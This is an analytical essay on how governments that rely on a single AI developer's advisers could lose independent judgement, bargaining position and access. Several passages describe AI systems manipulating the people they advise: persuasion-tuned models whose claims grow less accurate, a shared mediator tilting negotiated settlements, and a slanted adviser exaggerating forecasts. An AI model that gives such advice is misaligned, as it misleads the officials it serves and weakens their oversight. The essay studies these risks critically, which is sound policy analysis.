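In psychology, *automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice despite signs that it is wrong, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject such advice even when it is good. Experiments on both usually leave people some way to check the advice, so they show how people behave before epistemic capture, not after it.

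*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments run in the Netherlands, well before officials had today's chatbots. In the first, 605 adults played school board members who had to let one of three teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The researchers told half of them that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that consultants had, and told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which source to follow.

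When the scores came from an algorithm, only 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest one, compared with 11.9% when they came from consultants. Most followed the written assessment. A second experiment with 904 people again found no special deference to the algorithm, but people followed the score more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whoever had produced it. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither special deference to the algorithm nor an effect of stereotypes. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert.

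The result is evidence against the idea that people automatically obey a computer. But everyone had a second opinion on the same screen, written in plain language by somebody else. People used this independent evidence, so the result is only weak evidence of what they would do if the score and the written assessment came from one system.

Real officials also sometimes reject algorithmic advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a study of Kentucky, which in 2011 made judges consider a risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. Judges released more people at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. They were also more likely to override a low risk score when the defendant was black, so overriding the score did not always improve their decisions.

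In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who had a few seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received a suggestion, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

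In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's suggestion in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets had also done better in practice, getting 77% of aircraft right compared with the public's 52%. But practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, so the study doesn't show that skill at the task protected the cadets.

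Both groups failed to switch after correct advice in about 45% of the rounds, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. They concede that some people may have been confident in their first answer. The figure may also include people who had already agreed with the AI, because the comparison seems to cover all the easy rounds with AI advice. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in 45% of rounds, 702 people would produce about 1,580 such rounds, close to the 1,592 in the comparison. So the study is better evidence on how often people accept bad advice than on how often they fail to use good advice.

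The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they said testing was still under way. The description made little difference to the public's answers. This matters for epistemic capture because the cadets' response, which good training should produce, depends on an honest account of the testing. If a monopoly developer supplied that account, careful officials would be adjusting their trust to the developer's own claims.

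How easily people can check an answer probably has a large effect on whether they accept wrong advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people adopted wrong suggestions much more often, 61% of the time. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people looking at the easier aircraft pictures had a guide that was sufficient to determine the answer. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues also found that people made more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A government may therefore check advice least carefully when it comes from its most reliable adviser.

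### Losing skill and being persuaded

Officials who can check an answer today may lose the ability if they stop practising. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looked for such a loss among experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations carried out without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

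A fall of six percentage points within months is large, but doctors and patients were not randomly assigned, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of it. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from judging a draft budget. The study makes it more plausible that officials would lose skill, but it does not show how fast this would happen.

A ministry can lose skills through staff turnover even if no individual forgets anything. If 10% of its staff leave each year, fewer than half of the original staff will remain after seven years. Their successors may be just as able but may never have built a forecast or costed a policy without AI. Once all the original staff had left, nobody at the ministry would remember how it used to check such work.

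Officials who have no other way to check advice may judge it by how convincing it is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments that tested the persuasiveness of 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than model size or tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

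The participants were members of the public, who had little reason to prepare for the conversation and nothing to lose by changing their minds. A treasury official defending a budget would probably be harder to persuade. But the developer controls the training and the standing instructions, so it could make advice more convincing without making it better. If officials could judge the advice only by how convincing it was, they would count this as an improvement.

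### From one official to a whole ministry

In a ministry, several people normally review advice before anyone signs it. Suppose each of three reviewers would accept wrong advice 18% of the time, about the rate for the public in the aircraft experiment. If they worked independently, all three would accept it about 0.6% of the time. But a reviewer may look less carefully after seeing that a colleague has approved a file. If the first reviewer still accepts 18% of wrong advice, but the second accepts 60% of what reaches her and the third accepts 80%, about 8.6% gets through, roughly 15 times as much.

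Layers of review can also block good advice. If three reviewers each independently reject 20% of good advice, only about 51% of it passes all three. A ministry might therefore reject more good advice than an individual official would, while still accepting errors that all its reviewers tend to miss.

Officials have some protection against automation bias that people in an online experiment lack, because they answer to ministers, auditors, courts and parliaments. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews earlier findings that this bias falls when people must answer to others for their decisions, and rises when tasks are complicated or time is short. Much of officials' work is complicated and urgent.

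A chain of review also does not guarantee that anyone will reconsider the original answer. AlgorithmWatch reports a warning from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that chatbot answers may reach senior officials and ministers without anybody examining the trade-offs in them. Each person may assume that someone lower down has done so. Reviewers may also ask the same system to look for mistakes. This could catch an arithmetic error, but it would be a poor way to find a bias that came from the system's training.

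Procedures can produce the same result even when no individual is biased. Kahn and colleagues note that an army could order its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, and they suggest experiments with whole teams to test such effects. Similarly, a finance ministry could require written reasons from officials who depart from the system's forecast but not from those who accept it. An official with good reason to doubt the forecast might then accept it to avoid the extra work.

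## One adviser to all sides of a negotiation

A government that checks its adviser's work carefully can still lose out if the government it is negotiating with has the same adviser. Kirill Dmitriev, who negotiates for Vladimir Putin, told a Moscow conference in November 2026 that he uses AI to analyse draft peace agreements with Ukraine. He said one can ask it how to make an agreement reflect Russia's position more fully. He did not name the model, as the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported in *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026). Today a Ukrainian negotiator can ask the same model, or a competitor's, the opposite question, but under a monopoly developer both sides would have to use the same one.

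Officials tell an adviser things they would not tell an opponent, so if both sides use the same AI system, each may reveal to it what they would settle for. Its forecasts also influence what each side hopes to get, and both may end up asking it to propose a compromise.

### Forty units of room

Suppose one state wants to lease a harbour from another. The owner will accept any rent of at least 60, and the tenant will pay at most 100. Any rent in between leaves both states better off than no deal. At 62, the owner gains 2 and the tenant gains 38, while at 98 the owner gains 38 and the tenant gains 2. Whoever sets the system's behaviour can therefore move up to 40 units from one state to the other without either seeing a bad deal.

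Independent capacity helps less here than elsewhere. The owner's finance ministry could confirm that a rent of 62 is better than an empty harbour, but it could not find out that the tenant would have paid 98, because that figure is in the tenant's files.

The system can influence the settlement without proposing a figure. If it tells both governments to expect a rent of about 65, the owner will lower its demands, the tenant will refuse to go much higher, and they will probably settle near 65. The forecast will then look accurate, but a forecast of 95 would have looked just as accurate, so a good record on such forecasts is no evidence that the system is impartial.

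### A rule that splits the difference

A consortium could try to remove this discretion by writing a rule into the model specification. The system would ask both sides for their limits and propose the midpoint, which is 80 if both are honest. But each side can get a better deal by misreporting its limit.

| Owner's reported minimum | Tenant's reported maximum | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (true) | 100 (true) | 80 |
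| 80 | 100 (true) | 90 |
| 60 (true) | 80 | 70 |
| 85 | 75 | no deal |

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out how much each side would misstate its limit. If each state knows only its own limit, and each limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 120, then in their solution the owner reports two-thirds of its true limit plus 33⅓, and the tenant reports two-thirds of its true limit plus 20. The owner therefore reports about 73 and the tenant about 87, and the rent is still 80.

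The exaggerations cancel out in this case, but they prevent other deals. If the tenant's true limit were 75, it would report 70, which is below the owner's 73, and the talks would fail even though any rent from 60 to 75 would have suited both. The two states reach a deal only when the tenant's true limit exceeds the owner's by at least 20. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable, so the states still obtain 84% of the possible gains.

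Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that if the ranges of possible limits overlap, no rule can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy when both sides can misport their limits and both can refuse to take part. In the harbour example, the subsidy would have to average 13.3 per negotiation, which equals the average gain from making every worthwhile deal. Without a subsidy, no rule does better in this example than splitting the difference, even with the exaggeration it invites. The result depends on how the parties value money, and Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that a rule can sometimes secure every worthwhile deal under other assumptions.

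The consortium could still get honest reports if its system refused every deal in which the reported limits were less than 20 apart. For all other deals, the system would add 80 to the sum of the two limits and set the rent at one-third of the total. Exaggerating a limit by 3 would then move the rent by only 1 and might lose the deal, so each state would do best to report honestly. But the states would miss exactly the same deals as before, and the consortium would have to turn away governments that both wanted an agreement.

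The adviser could also announce a fixed rent of 80 in advance and let each side accept or refuse it. Neither side would gain by misreporting. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price can keep at least half of the possible gains despite private information, provided the median seller's limit is below the median buyer's. In the harbour example, a fixed rent of 80 would keep 75% of the gains. But somebody has to choose the rent, and both sides would report just as honestly if it were fixed at 95.

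All of these results assume that each side's limit is private. A system that had read both governments' budget papers and cabinet minutes would not need either side to report its limit. It could find every worthwhile deal, which no unsubsidised rule can do when the limits are private. It could also set the rent anywhere between 60 and 100. A government could protect itself by misleading its own adviser about its limit, but the advice it received would then be based on the wrong limit.

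Myerson and Satterthwaite also consider a broker who wants a profit and controls the only channel between the two sides. Under the broker's most profitable scheme in the harbour example, the tenant pays 100, the owner receives 60 and the broker keeps the remaining 40. The broker also blocks every deal in which the two sides' limits are less than 40 apart. Governments can bypass such a broker by talking directly, so a monopoly developer would have this much power only if diplomats had stopped negotiating without its system.

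### What a shared mediator can find

Most negotiations cover several issues, so a mediator who knows what both sides want can find trades that benefit both. If the tenant cares most about the length of the lease and the owner about inspecting ships, a long lease with strict inspections may suit both better than a compromise on each point. Such trades are hard to spot in large talks. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) summarises a panel on negotiations with dozens of parties and thousands of documents. One panellist said the negotiators of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had to process 55,000 public comments and map the positions of 193 countries.

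Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested an AI mediator on a quarrel about a basketball jersey. In 164 disputes, a person playing the seller argued with an AI system playing an angry buyer over a refund, two bad reviews and an apology. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none. Both kinds of mediator could see which issues each side cared about most. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The sellers' messages also became less negative after the AI stepped in, but not after human mediators did.

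The effect on results was weaker. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, differences that could easily be due to chance. Where the two sides' priorities differed most, the AI seemed to help them gain more in total than a human mediator, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Hale and Gratch did not test professional mediators, who would be a fairer comparison for a peace conference.

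Access to both sides' priorities may explain much of an AI mediator's advantage. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models negotiation tasks in which a teammate pressed hard for its own preferred split and threatened to leave. Leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the best deal for the team in only 14% of these conflicts. The score covered only tasks that each model had already solved alone with all the facts, so the models could identify a good deal but often failed to reach it when they had to argue with a teammate. That favours one mediator with both sides' files over two separate representatives, but both governments would have to hand them over.

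However, people may not follow a shared adviser's recommendations. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, all with access to the same AI model. In different games, the AI recommended offers, commented on the player's own offers, or bargained on the player's behalf. Its offers created more joint value than people's own, but players who only received advice often changed or ignored it. The groups' total gains rose significantly only when players could let the AI bargain for them, yet 44% of players liked the adviser best and only 19% preferred the version that acted for them. The shared adviser therefore had less control over the outcome than in the harbour example, but the groups also missed gains it could have brought them.

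### Whether the losing side notices

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade the belongings of 69 of its employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents bargained without consulting the employees. The company ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its best.

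For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, which is at most weak evidence that they noticed the difference.

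Anthropic found the gap because it could sell the same goods several times with different agents. A government negotiates a treaty only once, so it could not make the same comparison, though a foreign ministry would study a treaty far more closely than these people studied their deals. Under the Intelsat plan, countries outside the project would get restricted access to its systems. If that meant a weaker model, a non-member state might do worse in every negotiation with a member state and still think each result fair.

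Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a similar advantage in simulated supply contracts. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35% of the gains. When the models swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52% as the buyer. Strength was a less reliable advantage between models from different developers. Alibaba's most capable model in the study, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models.

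### Separate copies for each government

The developer could give each government its own instance of the system, with no shared memory and no way to pass information between them. The owner's instance, for example, would have no record that the tenant could pay 100. Ma, Su and colleagues (2024) interviewed thirteen experienced humanitarian negotiators about AI assistance and found that they worried about both confidentiality and bias in the models. Separate instances deal with confidentiality, provided that the developer keeps them apart, which would be a matter for treaty rules.

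Leaked limits may also be less useful to AI negotiators than expected. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told AI agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this but did not reliably get better deals, and opening offers largely determined the final agreement. But more capable systems could learn to exploit a leak, and a system that proposes the compromise itself does not need to be good at haggling to do so.

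Bias is harder to deal with, because separate copies of a model still share the same assumptions about what is fair and feasible. Liang and Xu's 9,840 simulated negotiations give some idea of how large the effect is. In one part of the study, the same model played both sides, and the buyer had information about demand that the seller lacked. The next table shows the buyer's average share of the gains for each company's most capable model, and the rent that split would produce in the harbour example.

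| Model on both sides | Buyer's share of the gains | Equivalent rent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 38% | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 54% | 78 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 91% | 63 |

Supply contracts differ from harbour leases, and these models are no longer the newest, so the rents are only illustrations. Still, the choice of developer changed the equivalent rent by more than 20 units without any leak. The three companies ranked in the same order when the agents could exchange only numbers. Liang and Xu could not tell which part of the training caused the differences.

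A government's instructions can matter even more, since the biggest influence on the split was how patient the researchers told each agent to be. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the sellers' higher asking prices. A government may therefore gain something by telling its agent precisely how harmful a delay would be, but its opponent can do the same.

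Under a monopoly, the same row of the table would apply to every negotiation between states. A model biased towards buyers would favour energy importers over exporters year after year, even if nobody at the developer had an opinion about energy. Each side could also easily predict the advice the other was getting from a separate copy. The tenant could describe the owner's situation to its own copy, ask for advice, and get much of the same advice as the owner.

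### How law firms treat the same conflict

American lawyers have long had rules about representing clients who oppose each other. The North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest* treats loyalty and independent judgement as essential. It allows a lawyer to represent clients whose interests conflict only under certain conditions, including informed consent from each client, confirmed in writing. Washington, D.C.'s version of *Rule 1.7* forbids some representation of conflicting interests in the same matter, even if every client agrees.

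Using different lawyers from the same firm does not solve the problem. Training material from the law firm McGuireWoods explains that no lawyer in a firm may act against any of the firm's current clients without consent, even on an unrelated matter. Separate instances of one AI system are like two lawyers at the same firm who never speak to each other, so they would not meet this standard. The comparison is imperfect, because Leveque's *A Clumsy Couple* points out that the American rules were written largely with litigators in mind. But a deal can raise the same suspicion as a lawsuit. Seminar material from the property trade body ICSC describes a client who gets a bad deal and accuses their lawyer of holding back to help the other side. A government with a disappointing treaty could suspect its AI adviser of the same thing, and would find it very hard to prove.

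When a conflict of interest prevents a law firm from representing both sides, one side can hire another firm. If a monopoly AI developer strictly followed the same rule, one state would have a frontier adviser and its opponent would have none, which would probably be worse for the opponent than sharing the adviser. A government's consent to sharing would also mean little if it would otherwise have to negotiate without comparable help.

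*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), which is about commercial AI assistants, sets out a more flexible standard. An adviser must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, and otherwise keep the conflict from affecting its judgement. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. A monopoly developer that advises both sides can't eliminate the conflict, and using a separate instance for each side would contain only part of it. The developer might then have its system help each state work out its own limit and look for useful trade-offs, but decline to suggest where between 60 and 100 the rent should fall. The two governments would settle the rent, the most contested issue, themselves, although the trade-offs the system mentioned could still favour one of them.

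## The power to withhold access

A government may keep using an AI adviser it distrusts because every alternative is worse. Whoever can withdraw the adviser then has power over that government, however good the advice is.

Suppose a finance minister wants to tax data centres. A slanted adviser could persuade her to drop the plan by exaggerating the number of jobs the tax would destroy. But even if she knew that the forecast was honest and the tax a good idea, she might drop it for fear that the developer would cut off her ministry. Slanted advice works best if she doesn't notice it, but a threat works by changing the consequences of her decision, so she has to know about it or at least suspect it. A threat can also sway a well-informed government that would have seen through slanted advice.

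A better test for real authority in this case is whether the minister would have decided differently if nobody could have taken her access away. She might have, even if nobody had threatened her. The earlier test, whether different advice would have changed the decision, would miss this case.

### Dependence and exit

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. A government depends on a developer more if it badly wants what the developer supplies, and less if it can get the same thing elsewhere. Developers can also depend on governments. A developer needs electricity, chips and legal protection from the state that hosts it, but may need almost nothing from a small state that only buys advice.

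In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy customers can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Complaints carry more weight when the customer could leave. A monopoly developer's customers could leave only by doing without frontier AI.

The approval model described earlier, in which the government finds the best option with probability E and the adviser with probability e, gives a rough measure of what leaving would cost. If the next-best adviser has the same congruence (α) but finds the answer with a lower probability e′, a government that has to switch loses

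(1 − E)(e − e′)αB.

With B = 100, e = 0.95 and α = 0.6 as before, the losses per year are:

| Next-best adviser | Government with E = 0.1 | Government with E = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 28.5 |
| Weak (e′ = 0.3) | 35.1 | 19.5 |
| Nearly as good (e′ = 0.9) | 2.7 | 1.5 |

A close rival removes most of the threat of withheld access, and independent capacity removes a good part of it. Better congruence strengthens the threat. If α rose from 0.6 to 1, the loss in the top left cell would rise from 51.3 to 85.5. Governments would therefore have more reason to fear losing access if the developer removed every slant from its advice.

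The total loss also depends on how long the ministry goes without a replacement. A ministry that lost 35.1 a year for four years, while it recruited and trained people, would lose about 140. If it needed only six months, it would lose about 18. Data and procedures add to the delay, because a ministry may have built its forms, training courses and case files around one system, and its staff may have thousands of saved instructions that work well only with that system. Hirschman described similar losses in trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that a country gains influence from its power to interrupt trade, and that this influence grows with the other country's gains from trade, the difficulty of adjusting, and the strength of the interests that want the trade to continue.

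### The restrictions on Anthropic's models in 2026

In June 2026, a US government order ended access to two frontier models within hours. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

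The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns. Froman lists other explanations circulating at the time in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, including that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission.

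The procedure gave foreign users no warning. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used a rule that lets it confidentially tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. The department cited a provision on military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. The essay argues that answering a prompt probably does not count as exporting a model. An official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

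Allies lost access along with everyone else. After weeks of negotiation, the EU obtained an offer of access to Mythos, then lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain lobbied for an exemption, but a source told the *Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* repeats that remark and adds that the US had reportedly meant to make Anthropic withdraw the models, not to target Britain or Europe. If so, Britain lost access because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government.

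At the G7 summit in France the following week, leaders discussed giving access to a limited number of "trusted partners", according to Rose, Rinke and Payne's *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). In public, the leaders promised closer cooperation on AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the EU and the US had to be strong partners, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that nothing binding came of it.

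On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos to a list of named organisations. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) cites a source who said there were more than 100, all in the US, and Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) gives a similar account. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

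The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to some future models and described its commitments as partly a continuation of existing work. Mythos remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic worked with the government to add others, including foreign partners.

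Access to Mythos was still contentious a week later, before NATO's summit in Ankara. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, describes European allies as frustrated by Washington's changes of course and building their own defence AI, though the official programme would barely mention the subject. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said that AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that the alliance had to adapt.

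On 17 July, CNBC reported that the US government was now deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, notes that the White House called participation voluntary but CNBC's two sources disagreed. The export controls were no longer in force by then, so if the sources were right, the government controlled access in practice without using any formal authority.

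In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request and that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. A US official said the request was made because the government wanted to secure its own systems first and because the developers were "American companies". Britain was losing a way to check models as well as to use them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, called this a "worrying precedent" and said that the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

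The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the US had reversed its request and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about it.

### Who held the switch

Throughout these events, the developer's home government controlled access. Anthropic objected to the June order but obeyed it the same day. A developer could sincerely promise never to cut off a customer and still have to do so if its government ordered it. The Intelsat project might also hire American companies. Unless its treaty overrode US export law, the US might then be able to cut off a foreign ministry without the other members' votes.

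None of the accounts shows the US demanding a policy change from an ally in return for access. The US government gave security reasons, and the clearest concessions came from Anthropic. The events are therefore better evidence of how quickly a government can lose access than of how much it would concede to keep it. A ministry that had used Fable for policy analysis could also have switched to an older Claude model or a competitor's, perhaps with a small loss of quality, because Fable was not the only model that could give good advice.

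### New Zealand and Ukraine

Intelligence sharing offers better evidence of what governments do when an ally withholds information over a political dispute. In February 1985, New Zealand refused a visit by the American destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the US would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The US cut back intelligence sharing and military exercises, and in 1986 suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty.

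New Zealand did not give in, and in 1987 it wrote its nuclear-free policy into law. The same year it announced a satellite interception station at Waihopai, which opened in 1989. The government presented the station as a step towards independence in intelligence. The journalist Nicky Hager argued in *Secret Power* (1996) that it tied the country more closely to the American-led network, and that much of the exchange of intercepted communications had continued throughout the dispute. The case therefore shows that a small state can resist a partial cut-off, but not whether New Zealand could have resisted a complete one.

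The US pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine was much shorter. American officials confirmed it on 5 March 2025, days after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky in the White House. Ukraine was using American intelligence to find targets and get warning of missile attacks. On 11 March it accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, provided that Russia did the same, and the US resumed sharing at once.

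The timing suggests that the pause worked, but the US had also stopped weapons deliveries, so nobody can separate their effects. Ukraine may also have judged that accepting the proposal would shift the blame to Russia if Russia refused. Emerson's account fits the difference between the cases fairly well. Ukraine needed the intelligence every day and had no quick replacement for much of it, whereas New Zealand was at peace and still had other partners.

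Ukraine also looked for other sources of intelligence. France said during the pause that it was continuing to share its own, and President Emmanuel Macron claimed in January 2026 that France now supplied two-thirds of what Ukraine received. Even if that figure is too high, the pause had given Ukraine a strong reason to depend less on the US.

### Whether the threat defeats itself

When a supplier cuts off customers, they learn to build their own systems or buy elsewhere, and the supplier loses its power over them. Froman expects that other countries may well prefer "AI sovereignty over serfdom", even if it means using worse systems. This would hurt the US, which wants its allies to build on American technology. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the June order showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).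 Britain's AI minister used the order to argue for more "sovereign AI capability".

It is less clear how much the order changed what these governments did. Shortly before 12 June, Canada had announced its plan to help middle powers develop an alternative, and the European Commission had announced its technology sovereignty package. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that a group of British companies also announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, but it casts doubt on whether such efforts will bring full independence. It also predicts that more countries will turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Announcing a plan costs much less than building a frontier model, so the order may have led more governments to announce alternatives than to stop relying on the developer.

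Under a monopoly that bans rivals, a government could not build a comparable system or buy one elsewhere. Under the Intelsat plan, if a non-member state tried to protect itself against losing access by building its own system without permission, the consortium would have grounds to cut it off.

The government could still rebuild its own expertise. In the approval model, a government with E = 0.1 and the excellent adviser gets 61.3 a year. If it left, raised E to 0.5 and used the weak adviser, it would get 59, minus 20 for the extra knowledge, as in the earlier example. It would be about 22 a year worse off even after the rebuilding was complete, so it would do better to accept a demand for concessions worth 10 a year. If it could buy from a rival that was nearly as good, it would leave rather than concede more than 2.7. The threat to withhold access would therefore drive the government away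 only if the developer asked for too much, and a ban on rivals raises the amount the developer can ask for.

Customers could also act together, which Emerson listed as one way to reduce dependence. The consortium would offer access partly to persuade non-member states to respect its ban on frontier training, so a state that lost access would have less reason to obey. If many states threatened to abandon the ban whenever the consortium cut off one of them, the consortium would have to take the threat seriously, provided they could get the chips. The plan's founders include several countries essential to the supply of advanced chips, so they might be able to stop the others from training comparable models.

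A developer could usually penalise a government without cutting off its access completely. It could delay a new model by a few months, supply a weaker version, or put a ministry's requests at the back of the queue, and cite security each time. Such a penalty might be too small to justify rebuilding the ministry's own expertise, and the ministry would find it hard to prove that it was being punished.

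## Advisers who came to rule and advisers who did not

A developer that can make a ministry wait longer for service has leverage as well as expertise. Some past advisers to governments had an army, some had loans to offer, and some had only their knowledge. The cases can be compared on four points: what the adviser knew that the ruler did not, whether force or money backed the advice, whether the ruler had another source of advice, and who ended up making the decisions.

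### British Residents in the Malay states

In the 1870s, Perak was a tin-mining state on the Malay peninsula with rival claimants to its throne. On 20 January 1874 its chiefs signed the Pangkor Engagement with the governor of the Straits Settlements, the neighbouring British colony. Britain recognised one claimant, Abdullah, as sultan. He agreed to receive a British officer called a Resident, "whose advice must be asked and acted upon" in everything except Malay religion and custom. Officials would collect taxes in the sultan's name but under the Resident's guidance. Perak would pay the Resident's costs.

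Under Abdullah's treaty with the British, "advice" meant something close to an order. The British knew more than the chiefs about accounts and policing, but far less about Perak. The first Resident, James Birch, was so tactless that he united the warring factions against him, according to Henry Barlow of the Royal Asiatic Society's Malaysian branch. Birch mishandled the allowances that chiefs expected in exchange for their tolls on tin, and disregarded Malay traditions when he tried to abolish slavery. Abdullah did consult other people, and the governor wrote to complain that he listened to bad advisers. But their advice was little use to him, because the treaty did not let him prefer it to the Resident's. Birch's opponents murdered him on 2 November 1875, Britain sent troops, and Abdullah ended up in exile.

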